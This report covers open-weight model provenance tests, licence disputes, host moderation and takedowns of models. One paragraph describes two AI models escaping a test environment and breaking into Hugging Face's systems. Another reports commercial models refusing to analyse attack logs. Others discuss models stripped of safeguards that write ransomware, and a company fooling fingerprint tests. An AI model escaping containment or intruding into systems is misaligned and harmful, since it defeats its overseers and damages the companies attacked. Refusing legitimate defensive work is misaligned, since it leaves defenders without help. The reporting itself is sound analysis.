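Error rates vary widely with the conditions. On the same 770 pairs, the test by Nikolic and colleagues caught only 19.4% at the 1% setting. In *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used the test on other models, it caught 91% of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm in 2,400. Prompt format probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues often fingerprinted the source model with plain text but prompted the suspect model in a chat format. When they used plain text for both,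 the older test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, though Stemma still caught more at the 1% setting. A developer investigating a commercial product can't choose how the product formats its prompts, so the harder conditions are more realistic.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a developer that wants to screen the whole market. Suppose Moonshot tests 1,000 products, of which 20 run on Kimi. At Stemma's main error rates, the test would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of Moonshot's accusations would be false. The test is much safer as a second check on a product that already looks suspicious for another reason.

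Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should take enforcement action on a Stemma score alone. They also assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to fool the test. A company that wanted to fool it could recognise questions from a well-known public exam and change its model's answers.

When there are many possible parents, a tester also needs to limit the chance of naming the wrong one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods don't guarantee such a limit, and proposes a method that produces a shortlist of likely ancestors. In an example with 50 candidates, two of them real relatives, the shortlist averaged 2.1 names and achieved 96% coverage.

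All these tests can show that two models are related, but not which came first. The order matters if each company accuses the other of copying. Li and colleagues infer it from the weights of the two models and a third from the same family. They treat each model as a point in space. Two companies that fine-tune the same parent usually change its weights in unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to its two children are roughly at right angles. The angle at each child is narrower, about 45 degrees if both changes are the same size. So of two related models, the one with the wider angle is probably the parent. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of tests on 176 language models, judged by the ancestry that their makers declared on Hugging Face. It needs both models' weights, so it can't be used when a company keeps its weights private.

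Nor can any of these methods tell a developer whether the other company had permission, or what its customers do with the product.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

The best-known alleged breach of a use restriction became public because the users published a paper about it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. In a June 2024 paper, they had described the tool as optimised for dialogue and question answering in the military field.

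Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and violated its ban on military use. Suing a military institute in China would have been unlikely to stop the work. ChatBIT's makers didn't depend on Meta for servers or customers, so Meta could withhold only later models from them, and it was publishing those openly too.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and contractors use Llama for defence and national security work. A developer can always make exceptions to its own ban. The American contractors had a reason to ask for one because they wanted to stay within the licence, while the researchers who wrote the paper had gone ahead without permission.

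The case also shows how little the compliance studies can detect, because ChatBIT could have had a perfect licence file and still broken the policy. If its makers hadn't written about it, Meta might never have known.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, the launch materials presented the model as Cursor's own and didn't mention an outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

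VentureBeat credits the discovery to a developer known as Fynn, who passed Cursor's traffic through a local server within hours of the launch and saw the model's identifier in a request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true, since the employees had good reason to check a claim that was spreading online.

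Users soon asked why Cursor hadn't displayed the name "Kimi K2.5", which the licence requires when monthly revenue exceeds $20 million. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. If it was relying on the public licence, it should have shown the name.

Cursor's Lee Robinson replied in a March 20 post, which Dataconomy reproduces, that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. The base's share of computing power does not affect the display rule, which covers derivatives and has no exception for a company that did most of the training itself.

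The second point was a better defence. Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an inference provider. In a statement that Willison quotes, Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor the same day, said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and described the arrangement as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". A developer can offer a business partner different terms from those it offers the public. Neither company published the contract, so it isn't clear whether the contract waived the display rule or Moonshot chose not to insist on it. Once Moonshot said it had authorised the use, nobody else could enforce its licence.

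Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it had been "a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement and promised to do better with the next model, The Decoder reported. Cursor kept that promise. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* names Kimi K2.5 as the base, as does Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5. This gives Moonshot public credit, although a line in an announcement is less than the prominent display in the product that the licence requires.

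Moonshot got this credit in about a day, without going to court or proving a breach. Cursor had customers and a reputation as a serious research company to protect, which helped. It also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms, since it depended on Fireworks for access to Kimi and for part of its training.

Four months later, Moonshot put a similar arrangement into its public terms for K3. These terms allowed a company in Cursor's position to use Kimi without disclosing it, as long as it bought access from a certified partner.

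### Rakuten, Harvey and the value of credit

Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce company, also used a Chinese base, building a 2026 model on DeepSeek V3. Its obligations to DeepSeek depend on which version it used. DeepSeek released the original V3 weights in December 2024 under its own licence, which included use restrictions that anyone modifying the model had to pass on. In March 2025 it released an updated V3 under the MIT licence. If Rakuten started from the updated version, it only had to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and the licence text with any copies it distributed. It didn't need permission or have to mention DeepSeek in its advertising or on its users' screens.

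Companies can easily overlook the MIT licence's requirement to include its copyright and licence notice, but they can fix the omission in minutes by adding a text file. People may still object when a company presents a model as its own without saying where it came from, but that is mainly a complaint about honesty, and the MIT licence does little to support it.

Some companies voluntarily name the model they built on. In August 2026 the American legal AI company Harvey said it had built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Kimi K3. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents this as a sign of demand for Chinese models. Harvey may have learned from Cursor's embarrassment that there is little to gain from hiding the name if users are likely to find it anyway, or it may have thought that a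 strong base model would impress its customers.

### What developers have won

No developer appears to have obtained damages or an injunction from anyone for breaking the licence of an openly released model.

Owners of software and books have done better. In 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL, according to Jewitt and colleagues' study of permissive licences. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had acquired, and the settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Jewitt and colleagues' study of licence chains. These claims relied on copyright in software and books, which is far more settled than any right in weights.

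Without a court victory, developers have relied on publicity and deals. Publicity costs almost nothing and can work overnight, but only if someone discovers the use and the company cares what people think. It got Moonshot a credit from Cursor but didn't give Meta any control over ChatBIT.

Deals can bring a developer money as well as credit. They appeal to companies that want something the public download doesn't include, such as technical help or certainty about their rights. Ollama's commercial licence for M2.7 is one example. Deals don't help with an anonymous user who already has the file and wants nothing else from the developer.

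A commercial partner can also switch to another model. In the post that credited Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. If Cursor replaces Kimi with that model, it won't need a licence from Moonshot or have to credit it.

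## What power do the hosting platforms have?

A host can act against a model much faster than a developer can. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company remove anything a user posts, "at our sole discretion", if it has a concern about the content. The company doesn't have to prove to a judge that the uploader broke a licence or that anyone owns the weights. Copies people have already downloaded keep working, but most newcomers look for models on a host, so the host's decisions largely determine which ones they find.

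### What a host controls

Anyone aged 13 or over can open a Hugging Face account, and uploaders promise that they have the rights to what they post. Hugging Face can restrict a model without deleting it. Its content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, lets staff ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the model, add a warning tag, disable access to it, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the account.

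Unranking a model could lose it most of its new users, because the site hosts more than 3 million models. The warning tag, "Not For All Audiences", helps people avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

Anyone who uploads a model can gate it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of how hosts moderate models, describes a box on the page for the coding model StarCoder that required users to accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading the files. The host supplies this tool, but the uploader decides whether to use it. Alder could gate its own page while the software firm left its nursing version open to everyone.

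Hugging Face also runs some models on its own servers, so it can switch off that service while leaving the files available for download. Its terms let it suspend or discontinue any service without notice.

Hugging Face can close an account "with or without cause", and then tries to delete all the owner's repositories within 90 days. It doesn't delete copies that other users have made. Anyone who makes a repository public also grants other users a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and adapt its contents through the site. ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Irrevocable User License* found that this clause was still in the terms in May 2026. Uploaders can delete their own repositories, but the terms don't entitle them to have other users' copies deleted.

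That broad permission doesn't necessarily override a model's own licence, because Hugging Face's terms leave a "reasonable and customary" licence in force. A user who wanted to sell a product built on MiniMax M2.7 might argue that its unusual non-commercial licence isn't customary, but the argument would be weak if they had also clicked to accept MiniMax's terms.

An uploader who loses a model by mistake has little chance of compensation. Hugging Face's terms generally cap its liability at what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, with exceptions for fraud and gross negligence.

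### Complaints, decisions and appeals

Hugging Face's content policy restricts sexual content involving minors, sexual content that depicts people without their consent, harassment, malicious code and infringement of other people's rights. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a clause that lets the company act outside these categories if AI developments create new risks. Hugging Face writes these rules and makes the initial decision in every case.

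| Route | Who can use it | What Hugging Face does | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model's page | Users of the site | Opens a public discussion; staff may act | The uploader can reply or change the model |
| Intellectual property notice | Someone who believes a model infringes their rights | Checks the notice, informs the uploader and disables the model | The uploader can file a counter-notice |
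| Complaint about a moderation decision | The user affected | Reviews the complaint and replies | EU users can go to a certified dispute body |

Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that someone who reports a model chooses a reason (ethical, legal, "not working" or other) and adds a description. The resulting discussion is public, so others can check the accusation and the reply. But a woman who publicly reported a model made to produce sexual images of her would draw attention to it. Staff also act on private reports.

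In one such case, Hugging Face employee no-mad told an app's owner, in a message titled *Illegal or restricted content*, that staff had flagged the app over images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the app, and to get it reinstated only had to remove the images or add safeguards, then reply. In another message with the same title, no-mad told an app's owner that they were responsible for keeping it within the law and the site's rules, even if they couldn't control how people used it. Both messages concern apps that Hugging Face itself hosts. Staff can see what such an app has produced, but not what a downloaded model produces elsewhere.

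ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period for suspending an account and no deadline for resolving a complaint. If a complaint fails, an EU user may go to an outside dispute body. In the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026), Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith but doesn't promise to accept the result.

### A developer's requests about other people's models

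Alder can change, gate or delete what is on its own page. It has no such controls on the software firm's page, so it has to ask for the nursing model to be removed, even though that model started out as Alder's.

Alder could send an intellectual property notice. Under the procedure in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, Hugging Face checks that the notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive, then disables the model. If the firm files a valid counter-notice, Alder has 14 US business days to take legal action to stop Hugging Face from restoring the model, and it would have to base that action on a copyright that no court has recognised. A firm with a good lawyer might contest the notice, while a volunteer would probably give up. A trademark complaint would be stronger, but only until the firm renamed its model.

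Hugging Face can also enforce a developer's licence under its own rules. Its August 2023 content policy restricted anything that violated "an applicable License", and the company applied this to a model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. The model was built with an open-source singing-voice project whose licence banned religious and political uses, and Hugging Face staff cited that ban when the company removed the model in 2023. The company didn't need a court to find that the licence was valid or that it bound the model's creator.

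The case also shows how someone could use a licence to suppress political speech. Hugging Face first redacted the removal request, then said the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials had been involved, and they found no published request to remove a second Xi model. In 2021, the Chinese authorities had sent GitHub similar requests that cited Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

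Gorwa and Veale doubt that hosts can keep enforcing licences this way. Hugging Face has no fixed list of recognised licences, so its staff could have to interpret any condition a developer thinks of, including what counts as "political". On other platforms, rights holders usually start copyright disputes, but Hugging Face seemed willing to enforce a licence without a formal legal notice. This helps developers who can't or won't sue, as long as the host agrees with them.

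### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale attribute much of the difficulty of moderating models to the fact that a model is both content and a tool. A model can reproduce private or copyrighted material from its training data, so a host may have reason to treat it like a post on a social network. But people can also use the same model for purposes its maker never intended. This makes a model harder to judge than an offensive picture, because a moderator can't see everything that people will do with the model.

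In 2022, before Hugging Face had a content policy, Yannic Kilcher uploaded a model called GPT-4chan to the platform. Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and YouTuber, had trained an existing language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum. He also used it to post on the forum more than 30,000 times. When a graduate student gave the model a harmless sentence about climate change, it produced an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

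Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he was willing to keep the files online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people without technical skills run the model. Staff later blocked the model completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and this one could have helped researchers train software to detect hate speech.

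Hugging Face's first written rules, published in August 2022, covered comments and discussions, but for models the company only invited public feedback. In June 2023 it adopted one policy for both. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it made consent a central value and promised to intervene in disputes between users "only when necessary". Staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

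GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy similarly bans projects designed for or promoting non-consensual sexual imagery. Staff consider a project's configuration and marketing when they judge its purpose. Judging projects by purpose leaves room for legitimate research, but it also gives uploaders a reason to write more innocent descriptions.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October Hugging Face removed one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. The same uploader still had several other "unrestricted" models on the site in November, and other people's models were still advertised for attacks. One model's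 makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and software that records what people type.

The 6,500 models are only about 0.2% of those on the site, and the tag doesn't prove that a model breaks the rules. The policy clause in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model that answers every question might help a burglar or a novelist, so its purpose is debatable. Leaving up a model described on its own page as being for cyberattacks is much harder to defend.

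Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left others up. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, had given a general answer about deepfake models in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. She said the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report it. If enforcement depends mainly on reports, models that nobody reports can stay up, which could explain the uneven results.

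George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned that people can now get nearly the best AI capabilities "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Anthropic tested an open model that several of these uploaders had modified and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safety restrictions.

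Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering ready-made models to everyone. He suggested that people needed to talk to Hugging Face about it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, went further and argued that the benefits of such models don't outweigh their risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

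Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, replied that the result is simply "an answering machine" and that most demand comes from legitimate research. Even Woodward agreed that security professionals can use these models to investigate vulnerabilities. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, felt torn. 何 reports that he wanted a way for people to customise models without removing every safeguard.

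Hugging Face had its own reason to value models that refuse less. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Commercial American models refused to process the attack logs because they contained live exploit code. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company instead ran an open Chinese model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Delangue said afterwards, "We defended ourselves with an open model".

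The incident is good evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for hosting models advertised for attacks, since Stan says only that the model that helped was an ordinary open model running locally. Woodward seems right to distinguish skilled attackers, who would hardly notice if Hugging Face removed those models, from unskilled ones, who would have more work to do. Hugging Face could also ask uploaders to let only security researchers download them. The uploader of one "unrestricted" model already gates access, but people only have to accept conditions to get it.

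### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, which hosts image models, had a much larger problem with models of real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. About 80% were LoRAs, small files that change what a larger image model produces and that people can make on a home computer.

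Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. Some of the people weren't famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. A fairly small community of 2,804 uploaders made the models. Half of them had posted only one, while a single user had posted 975.

Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may have disguised the purpose of their models to stay within the rules. The group didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so it couldn't measure how many of the models people had used to make sexual images.

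They also examined models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of image generators. On Hugging Face, 197 of 5,158 (3.8%) were deepfake models, compared with 1,884 of 10,191 (18.5%) on Civitai. Across both sites, 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. They sampled the two sites differently and, on Civitai, counted only LoRAs, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how the two companies enforce their rules.

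Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, so all 197 models probably broke its policy. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site but didn't explicitly ban models of real people. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with a portrait that wasn't suggestive, and people who downloaded the model could use it to make pictures that were.

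Civitai enforced some rules well. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. It was also removing five to ten such models a month. So Civitai could police its site when it chose to, and the thousands of adult deepfake models were there because its rules did not exclude them.

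Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before removing their models, and users hurried to copy them to Hugging Face.

Civitai relies on payment companies to sell Buzz, a virtual currency priced at $5 for 5,000, which users can give to people whose models they like. The payment companies didn't own or host the models and had no licence to enforce, but in this case one of them had more practical power over a model family than Stability AI, whose OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion had banned harassment since 2022.

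Payment processors are unelected and little noticed, and they don't have to consider a model's value to researchers or artists. Hugging Face also uses an outside processor for its paid services, so it could face the same pressure. But most of its models have nothing to do with sexual images, and a company with large business customers may find it easier to replace its processor.

### Inference providers as a second gate

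A host loses control of a copy when someone downloads it. An inference provider keeps the model on its own servers, so it can still cut off a deployer such as the health app, add filters, or stop offering the model.

This power depends on how hard the model is to run. The deployer could move the 15-gigabyte nursing model to a computer in its own office. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected. Just storing the weights in memory would take about twenty Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $550,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues used for Llama 3.1. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore have to buy access from a provider, even though anyone may download it.

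Moonshot's licence gives it some control over those providers, because the larger ones need a separate agreement before they can sell access to K3. Moonshot could use the agreement to demand a share of revenue, set quality standards or bar sales to certain customers. It could also refuse to sign, or end an agreement with a provider that breaks it. MiniMax, which complained that providers were running badly compressed versions of its models, could use a similar contract to enforce quality standards.

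These agreements let Moonshot recover part of the control it gave up by publishing the weights. It still needs the providers to cooperate, because they hold copies that Moonshot can't switch off. Small providers don't need an agreement, so a customer the large ones turn away might still find a seller.

Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud service. This lets it cut off any customer directly, as OpenAI can with its closed models, but customers can't take the weights elsewhere and other companies can't help it meet demand.

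Hugging Face can both host model files and provide inference. If the health app ran on one of its paid services, Hugging Face could stop the app as well as delete the public files. A deployer can limit this risk by keeping its own copy of the weights and arranging a second provider in advance.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of $150 million. It is also nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation, and the deal would be Nvidia's largest acquisition, ahead of its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in 2019. The deal was due to close in 2027, so Nvidia did not yet own Hugging Face in early December 2026.

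In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and support models "from every model builder". Developers could keep choosing their own clouds, inference providers and hardware, and wouldn't have to use Nvidia's processors. These promises matter to Nvidia's competitors because Hugging Face works with rival chips, a neutrality that Stanciuc considers a big reason for its popularity. They also matter to Chinese developers, whose models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, according to Stan.

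Huang didn't mention the content policy or who will decide complaints and appeals after the purchase. He suggested that Nvidia could help improve safety but didn't explain how. The announcement also gives no closing date and doesn't cover regulatory approval, how long the promises will last, or what anyone could do if Nvidia broke them.

Nvidia also publishes models, including more than 500 on Hugging Face. Huang calls the company the site's largest contributor of open models and data. As the site's owner, Nvidia could rank its own models above a competitor's without removing anything or requiring anyone to buy its chips. Users might not notice, because the promises about choice don't cover search results.

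Buying Hugging Face would also let Nvidia decide complaints about breaches of its own licences. At present, if someone uploads a derivative that breaks the guardrail clause in Nvidia's October 2025 licence, Nvidia has to ask Hugging Face to remove it, as Alder would. After the purchase, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot would still have to ask a host, which would then belong to a competitor.

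## Does taking a model down remove it from use?

Anyone who has a copy of a deleted model can upload it again. A takedown may still be worthwhile because many people won't search hard for a missing model.

### Requests to hosts

Meta tried to contain leaked weights in March 2023. On February 24 it had offered LLaMA, the first Llama model, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan to the complete files, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also send pieces of a file to each other, so Meta had no central host to ask to delete the files. Users soon also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, which do act on legal notices.

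On March 20 a contractor for Meta wrote to GitHub accusing one project, llama-dl, of hosting the weights or helping people download them. The contractor added in Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) that, based on a sample it had reviewed, all or most of the project's forks (linked copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's rights. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all of them and took down 403 repositories.

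According to GitHub's takedown policy, US law shields a host from liability for its users' infringing uploads if the host follows the notice procedure. Hosts therefore have a strong reason to comply even when a claim is doubtful, and GitHub didn't have to decide whether anyone can own a copyright in weights. At least one user drafted a counter-notice arguing that a model trained on public data isn't protected by copyright, but Meta never tested that argument in court.

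When Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice, the BitTorrent link to LLaMA's weights had already been circulating for more than two weeks. The notice removed a convenient way to get the model, but the weights were still widely available. Many users lost interest in the leaked files that summer, when Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed commercial use.

Meta seems to have had more success in 2026 with Heretic, Weidmann's project for removing models' safeguards. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project deleted all its Llama derivatives after hearing from a company that represented Meta. Techyon was summarising a Reddit post and doesn't give Meta's legal grounds, though the Llama 4 policy's ban on removing safety measures would be an obvious one. The project then put a copy of its code on a German site and planned to add others elsewhere.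 Meta got some finished models removed, but anyone who has the tool and a copy of Llama can still make the same kind of derivative at home.

An ownership dispute can also block a takedown request. In 2022 Runway, an American company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power to train it, asked Hugging Face to remove the model as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c of Hugging Face replied that Hugging Face didn't know what the two firms had agreed. He marked the page as disputed and asked both sides to explain themselves publicly.

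Runway's chief executive denied any breach, credited the model to researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability then withdrew its request. One commenter pointed out that version 1.5 continued the training of earlier versions, whose licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute derivatives. On that reading, Stability would have struggled to stop Runway even if it had persisted.

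Hugging Face didn't need a rights holder's request when it blocked GPT-4chan the same year, but it couldn't recall copies people had already saved.

### Developers that delete their own models

A developer can delete its own model page without a legal argument. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. The team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release.

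In those few hours, several people downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority found a link to several more copies in the team's own Discord channel.

OctoAI, an inference provider, had started serving the largest version and kept it running under a different name. It reported that the withdrawal caused a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic. OctoAI then had Vijil, a testing company, test the model with 9,900 prompts. The model passed 98.33% of the tests, compared with 89.46% for the Mistral model that Microsoft had built it from, which had not been withdrawn.

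The result suggests that Microsoft's concern was procedural. But the test wasn't a full safety check, since only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks and a toxicity score wouldn't capture some of the harmful tasks that Microsoft's board tests for. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good score. Still, the withdrawal left people using a model that Microsoft had not finished checking, and made it harder for Microsoft to reach them with the results of its checks.

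Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024 after months of criticism. Stanford researchers had found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the model. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory suggested in Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", so that the model would survive only in obscure corners of the internet.

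Two AI safety experts were asking Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted the model when it disappeared from Hugging Face. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), they called the removal a triumph that came "seemingly in response to our questions". Hugging Face said it hadn't removed the model. Runway told ABC News (*Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*) that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing makes it plausible that outside pressure led to the removal, but doesn't prove it.

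Stability's position had changed too. In 2022 it had claimed version 1.5 as its intellectual property, but it now stressed to IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained the model.

By September 7, nine days after Runway deleted the model, a copy was on Hugging Face, and it was still there more than a year later. Civitai had never removed its version, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would do so only if there was evidence of misuse. The main hosts did not act together, as Thiel's plan required them to.

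Stability AI itself later withdrew Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1. Its *stable-diffusion-2-1-base* was still on Hugging Face in late September 2025, but the official pages later disappeared, along with the company's GitHub repository for the models. In *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, lzwjava attributes the removal to a clean-up of old models and preparation for the European Union's AI Act, but this explanation is uncertain because lzwjava generated the page with AI.

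| Takedown | Who sought it | Stated ground | Copies | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Stability AI | Leak of intellectual property | Original stayed online | A temporary warning on the page |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Concern about the model and its use | Earlier downloads unaffected | No access through Hugging Face |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta | Copyright | On BitTorrent before the notice | 403 GitHub repositories offline |
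| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Missed safety test | Back within hours | Official release ended |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | Model no longer maintained | Back within nine days | Official address stopped working |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1, 2025 | Stability AI | Unconfirmed | Unofficial copies available | Official pages and code gone |
| Heretic's Llama models, 2026 | Meta | Not reported | Users can make new ones | Project deleted its models |

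### Downloads after a deletion

Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 give a rough measure of how much use a takedown prevents. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group that studies online platforms, found that people and programs had downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before Runway deleted it. The main unofficial copy, on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025. By November the figure had fallen to 2.36 million. These counters normally cover the previous 30 days, so this one copy was still getting more than a third as many downloads as the original had, well over a year after the deletion.

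Much of the decline may have been unrelated to the deletion, since image generators were improving quickly and users had reasons to switch. The same unofficial account also hosts a version of the model that fills in missing parts of a picture. Downloads of that copy fell 86% between April and November, from 3.31 million to 476,000, although it stayed online throughout.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, because software often fetches models automatically. One company that starts a hundred new servers could add a hundred downloads. The count for a single copy leaves out downloads from Civitai, downloads of other copies on Hugging Face and file-sharing.

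To measure a takedown's effect properly, a researcher would have to count downloads of all copies before and after the removal, then compare the change with the change for a similar model that stayed online. The WizardLM-2 reports don't allow this, since 404 Media established that several people had uploaded copies but not how many others downloaded them. The counters for Stable Diffusion show that heavy use continued, but they can't show how much heavier it would have been if Runway had kept its page online.

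### What becomes harder

A takedown causes the most immediate trouble for software that downloads a model from a fixed address. A program that uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 may download "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" the first time it runs, then reuse the saved files. After Runway took the model down, such a program would keep working on a machine that already had the files but fail on a new one until someone changed the address.

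ByteDance had published a model whose sample code pointed to Runway's page. A month after that page was deleted, CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, proposed a two-line correction. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the error was about their licence and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user explained that the page no longer existed and gave them the address of the unofficial copy.

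Losing code can cause as much trouble as losing weights. In *Issue installing Stable Diffusion*, a thread on a Manjaro operating system forum, a user couldn't install a popular program for making images because its installer tried to fetch code from Stability's deleted GitHub repository. The program's developers fixed this by switching to a volunteer's copy, according to lzwjava. People who had already installed the program weren't affected, except that they could no longer get updates from Stability.

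These obstacles are small for a programmer but larger for everyone else. In the Hugging Face thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, users who preferred that model's artistic style asked someone to bring it back, and one offered to pay. Another user gave them links to copies. When someone asked for a version they could use online without installing anything, nobody could suggest one.

People who find a copy still have to decide whether to trust it. In *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, ethanc8 (2024) listed replacements for the team's older models, which also seemed to have disappeared, but warned that they hadn't checked whether the files matched the originals. An altered copy could have weaker safeguards or a hidden flaw. Some older model files can also run harmful code when opened.

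Users can check whether a copy matches the official file by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The check only works if someone recorded the official file's hash before the deletion. Otherwise, users have to trust the uploader. Comfy-Org, which develops image-generation software, has an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that PromptLayer says preserves the model exactly as Runway released it. An archive from a known organisation is safer than a stranger's upload, though it won't provide security fixes from Runway.

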